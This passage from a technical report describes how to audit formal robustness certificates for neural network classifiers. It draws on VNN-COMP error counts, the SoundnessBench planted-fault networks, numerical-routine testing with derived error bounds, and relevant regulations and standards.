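| Certifier | Unproved Python program of about 2,000 lines, 12 rounds of Gram iteration; theory proved in Rocq 8.20.1 with listed axioms | Published |
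| | Hash or version number of the program | Blank |
| Voiding changes | New weights or preprocessing; a coarser number format; loss of subnormals, unless the certifier used the enlarged constants; Winograd convolution or matrix units that cut off digits | Blank in the paper; entries inferred from its assumptions |

The published entries contain nearly all the mathematics. The blank entries are mostly records that the operator's software could produce automatically, such as hashes and version numbers. Winograd convolution could not affect this network, which has no convolutions, but the entry would matter for a successor that has them.

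Many entries are the same for every image, so a live system could store them once, hash that record, and attach only the hash, input, class, margins and deductions to each decision.

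## Auditing certificates and their implementations

A certificate with every field filled in can still be false, so someone other than its issuer should check it. The table sets out a six-step audit. The sequence is inferred, but published tests support most of the steps.

| Step | Faults it can find | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the deployed files and environment with the certificate | Wrong model file, number format, library or batch size | Errors in the certificate itself |
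| 2. Recompute a sample of certificates with another certifier or a proof checker | Bugs and rounding errors in the first certifier | Mistakes that both programs share |
| 3. Search for counterexamples on the target machine | False certificates, whatever the cause | Counterexamples that the search does not reach |
| 4. Run the certifier on networks with planted faults | Bugs that those networks trigger | Bugs in operations that those networks lack |
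| 5. Test the numerical routines against derived error bounds | Coarse accumulators, wrong rounding, skipped terms | Errors that stay within the bound on the test inputs |
| 6. Repeat after every relevant change | Faults that an update introduces | Changes that nobody records |

### Files, environment and specification

The auditor hashes the deployed weights, compares the result with the hash in the certificate, and lists the hardware, libraries and settings in use. Because this list can be incomplete, the auditor should also run some stored inputs at the live system's batch size and compare the scores with those on record. In a repeatable environment, even a one-bit difference reveals a change, including a change to an unlisted setting. If the accumulation order varies between runs, two margins from an unchanged system can differ by up to twice the certificate's error bound for that input,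 so the auditor can't detect changes with smaller effects.

The certifier and the auditor's tools must also interpret the property the same way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of the VNN-LIB language had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser. Each tool came with its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0 adds a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for several programming languages.

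### Recomputing certificates

If an independent program confirms all 300 certificates in a random sample, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would fail to confirm fewer than 1% of all the certificates. But attackers don't pick certificates at random, so the auditor should also check the ones that passed by the smallest margins.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020, gives some idea of how often certifiers are wrong. The organisers run every tool on the same networks and properties, and a tool can report that a property holds, that it is violated, or give no answer. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time. That accuracy is far too low for a security-critical system.

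The organisers usually do not know whether a property holds. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that proves it. If no tool can do so, the organisers count the property as holding. In 2023, Marabou reported that every property in a set of vision transformer problems held, and no other tool found a violation, so its answers counted as correct. The organisers later found that Marabou's results were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

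In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one incorrect result. Agate, which its developer describes as a work in progress, had 955, NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. These counts include not only false certificates but also violations that a tool reported without supplying the input. The other five tools had no incorrect results. One of them, Vibecheck, came second even though its developers call it "vibe-coded", which usually means that AI wrote most of the code. A clean record is limited evidence of correctness, because an error counts only if another tool finds a counterexample.

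A second certifier may fail to certify an input because it is more conservative, so its failure does not refute the certificate. The auditor should report these unresolved cases separately from confirmed and refuted ones. For a certificate about the deployed network, the second certifier or the proof checker must also account for the network's rounding.

### Confirming counterexamples

A single counterexample disproves a certificate, but only if the auditor checks it on the implementation that the certificate covers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another because the machines rounded differently. The organisers, who had not noticed this problem in earlier years, scored the 2025 results twice, first with no tolerance and then accepting counterexamples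 that missed the specification by up to 10^-6.

| Tool | Incorrect results, no tolerance | Incorrect results, tolerance of 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The tolerance added 433 incorrect results. Comparing the two sets of scores shows that all of them were answers of "holds" that had counted as correct without the tolerance. These answers were not necessarily wrong. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the problem, because a property can hold for the original region and fail for a slightly larger one. One tool can then prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed version.

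The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run each proposed counterexample with fixed software versions, on the processor of the machine that the tool's developers chose. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and counts against tools that reported the opposite. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10^-4, the tool still gets full points, but the result does not count against other tools. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also involves rounding, so the verdict on a borderline input can still depend on the software.

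An auditor can be stricter because the certificate specifies the network it describes. The auditor should save the exact bits of the input, compute its distance from the certified input in exact fractions, and reject it if the distance exceeds the radius. The auditor should then classify both inputs twice, once in exact arithmetic and once on the target machine.

| Class differs in exact arithmetic | Class differs on the target machine | Conclusion |
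|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The certificate is false for both the real-number and the deployed network |
| No | Yes | A certificate for the deployed network is false |
| Yes | No | A certificate for the real-number network is false |
| No | No | The input is not a counterexample |

The search should run the deployed implementation. Szász and colleagues point out that such a search never rejects a true certificate, but a search on a different implementation might.

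For certificates based on Murray's check, the auditor can detect some errors without finding a change of class, because the inequalities behind the check also set a lower bound on the exact margin throughout the ball. In the earlier example, the computed margin at x is 0.95, the deduction for the radius is 0.9 and the error bound at x is about 0.006, so no point in the ball can have an exact margin below 0.044. If the auditor finds a point with a margin of 0.03, either the Lipschitz constant or the error bound must be wrong, or the deployed network does not follow the assumed arithmetic. This test is inferred from the theorem and should find faults more often than a search for changed classes.

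### Networks with planted faults

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built small classifiers that have known counterexamples in regions where ordinary attacks find none. A certifier that certifies such a region must be wrong. They made the networks as follows:

1. They drew random inputs with 10, 25 or 75 values and allowed each value to change by up to ε, which was 0.2 or 0.5.
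2. For half of the inputs, they planted a counterexample by moving every value up or down by at least 98% of ε. It therefore lies close to a corner of the region, and a region with 25 values has about 34 million corners.
3. They trained the network to misclassify the planted point by a margin of about 0.01. A larger margin would have made the point easier to find.
4. At the same time, they trained the network to classify correctly every altered input that an attack found. They kept the altered inputs from the last 300 rounds, because training on new ones alone tended to undo earlier progress.
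5. They attacked the finished networks much harder, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and a separate collection of attacks. They kept only the planted counterexamples in regions where all these attacks failed.

Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 passed the last step. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, changing each value by less than 0.001 was enough, on average, to turn a planted counterexample into a correctly classified point. A search can therefore miss a counterexample even after millions of steps, at least in a network designed to hide it.

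The researchers then ran four certifiers on the 206 regions, with a limit of 100 seconds for each. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT can divide a hard problem by the states of individual neurons or by parts of the input region, and they tested both methods.

| Certifier | False certificates | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, dividing by neuron state | 10 | Average pooling |
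| α,β-CROWN, dividing the input region | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, dividing by neuron state | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, dividing the input region | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh and vision transformer |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | Cannot run the vision transformers |
| PyRAT | 0 | Cannot run the vision transformers |

The errors on average pooling came from auto_LiRPA, a package that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. An average pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its mean. The package assumed that neighbouring windows never overlap, and when they did, it gave wrong bounds without warning. An auditor who checked certificates from α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would have seen the two tools agree on false results. The developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, although its developers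 suspect the connection to the Gurobi solver.

Some of the researchers behind the benchmark also develop α,β-CROWN, so they exposed a bug in their own program. This makes it less likely that they chose the tests to favour it.

Zero false certificates is not always reassuring, because a certifier that certifies no difficult regions also issues none. Zhou and colleagues included ordinary regions, without planted counterexamples, which make this problem visible. On the networks with one convolutional layer, PyRAT certified 25% of these regions and α,β-CROWN certified 45% when dividing by neuron state. The auditor should report both the number of false certificates and the share of ordinary regions certified.

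SAT ReLU, another VNN-COMP benchmark, consists of problems with known answers. Each network represents a logical formula with up to 100 variables, and the property is violated exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula. Half of the 100 formulas have such an assignment, so the benchmark can expose certifiers that report nonexistent violations as well as those that miss real ones.

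In both sets, the faults come from the networks' design, not rounding. A margin of 0.01 is probably thousands of times larger than the float32 errors in networks this small. To test for rounding errors, the auditor should add the manipulated networks described earlier, which contain large cancelling values or respond to their environment. Both sets are public, so a dishonest supplier could build a certifier that recognises them. The auditor can train new networks with the same method and keep them secret.

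### Testing the numerical routines

A certificate for the deployed network assumes that every numerical routine rounds only where and how its error analysis allows. Developers usually test a GPU routine by comparing its output o with a reference value r and accepting the output if

|o − r| ≤ atol + rtol·|r|,

where atol and rtol are fixed tolerances that someone has chosen by hand. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, found one test with an atol of 10,000. Over the history of 11 software libraries, developers had loosened such tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they had tightened them.

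Fixed tolerances can also reject correct routines. In one example, the true value was about 0.00146491 and the routine returned 0.00146484. The reference ran in bfloat16 and returned 0.0018158, so the test flagged the routine although the error was in the reference.

Shi's tool, numoracle, calculates a separate error bound for each output value. The tester writes a short reference program that specifies the number format of every intermediate result but leaves the order of additions open. The tool runs this program in float64 on the test input and tracks how large the rounding errors can become. It then checks whether each output value of the routine being tested lies within its bound.

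A second check is possible because the final rounding can produce only certain numbers. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2^-7, or about 0.0078, apart. Suppose the value before the final rounding is within 0.0001 of 1.904. Every value in that range rounds to 1.90625, so any other output is wrong. A routine that truncates instead of rounding returns 1.8984375. Its error of 0.0056 would pass a check based only on the unit roundoff, which allows 0.0074 here.

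To compare the tests, Shi introduced 124 faults into 13 routines from three libraries for language models. Some reduced the precision of a running sum, some cut off digits when storing a result, and others shifted the end of a loop by one position. A test catches a fault if, on the same input, it rejects the faulty routine and accepts the correct one.

| Test | False alarms in 3,600 correct runs | Faults caught, of 124 |
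|---|---|---|
| Derived bounds (numoracle) | 0% | 116 |
| Formula based on number format and sum length | 17.9% | 83 |
| atol = rtol = 0.01 | 5.8% | 76 |
| PyTorch's default tolerances | 33.6% | 59 |

The libraries' own tests cover fewer cases. On the inputs they cover, they caught 77 faults, while the derived bounds caught 106. Carefully tuning the tests' tolerances narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Among 400 tuned tolerance settings for one library, those with at most 1% false alarms in every group of inputs caught no more than 31 of 53 faults, while the derived bounds caught 50.

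Shi designed both the tool and the artificial faults, so the results on real bugs matter more. In eight of nine historical cases, the tool detected the error and accepted the corrected version. In one of these, a wrong memory offset had gone unnoticed in a library whose test mostly used tolerances of 0.5. The tool also rejected the repaired routine on certain inputs because of a second bug, which the library's developers fixed in a later release. In the ninth case, the code rounded at a different point than another library did, but it lost no accuracy.

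The eight artificial faults that the tool missed show why the choice of test inputs matters. Some normalisation routines divide by the square root of a mean square plus a small constant. Putting the constant in the wrong place usually changes the result by about one part in a million, which is too little to detect. But for inputs whose mean square is about as small as the constant, the result changes by orders of magnitude, and the tool caught the fault every time.

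The bounds also depend on assumptions about the hardware, which the tool checks by running each mathematical function on about four million inputs. This takes less than a minute for each combination of GPU and compiler. The checks provide evidence for the assumptions but don't prove them. A later test with one very large product and many tiny ones produced errors up to 1.97 times an earlier version of the bound, so Shi enlarged it. The checks also showed that PyTorch's float32 square root on a CPU was not correctly rounded for 17% of the sampled inputs. A certifier that uses this function to compute a norm and assumes correct rounding could return a radius that is too large.

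The tool's default bounds assume that rounding errors average out to zero, which is not safe for a certificate. The tool also has a mode without this assumption, and that mode caught as many faults as the default in the main tests. An auditor can use this mode to check whether a routine stays within the worst-case error that the certificate allows. A pass covers only the tested inputs, so the certificate still needs a bound for the whole ball.

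None of the 13 routines is a convolution, so the auditor of an image classifier would have to write new reference programs. The reference programs for the tested routines were mostly 2 to 29 lines long. Checking a result took about 80 times as long as computing it, which is acceptable in an audit but probably too slow to do for every live decision.

### Repeating the audit

A change to one part of the system does not require repeating every step.

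| Change | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|
| Hardware, driver, library, compiler or batch size | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Version or settings of the certifier | 2 and 4 |
| Weights or preprocessing | 1, 2 and 3, after issuing new certificates |
| Number format | All steps, after issuing new certificates |

Past results are a poor guide to new versions. NeuralSAT had 5 incorrect results in the 2025 competition with no tolerance and 94 in 2026, while nnenum went from none to 58. The test problems and rules also changed, so the programs did not necessarily get worse. Hardware differences also affect the bounds. Shi's measurements suggest that the matrix units of a newer Nvidia GPU cut off digits after every 16 products, rather than every 8 as on the A100.

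Repeating an audit is practical only if most of it runs automatically. The VNN-COMP organisers have published their evaluation platform, which installs a certifier in an isolated environment and runs it on a set of problems. An operator could use it for steps 2 and 4. The tests on the target machine need software that runs the deployed network itself.

### Laws and standards

Once Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies, high-risk AI systems will be legally required to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. An operator could submit audit records as part of the evidence of compliance. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, and NIST's AI 100-2 classifies attacks on machine learning and defences against them. Both documents are voluntary unless a contract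 or regulator requires them.

Civil aviation regulators accept detailed standards for software tools as a way to show compliance. Under DO-330, a tool needs qualification if developers use it to replace a required check and do not verify its output. An independent proof checker that examined every certificate could therefore shift much of the qualification work from the certifier to the checker, which is a simpler program. Under DO-333, which covers formal methods, developers are expected to justify that their method is sound and to state and justify their assumptions, including those about the target computer. For a neural network, an auditor could reasonably ask for the rounding analysis, the tests of the numerical routines and the record of the computing environment.
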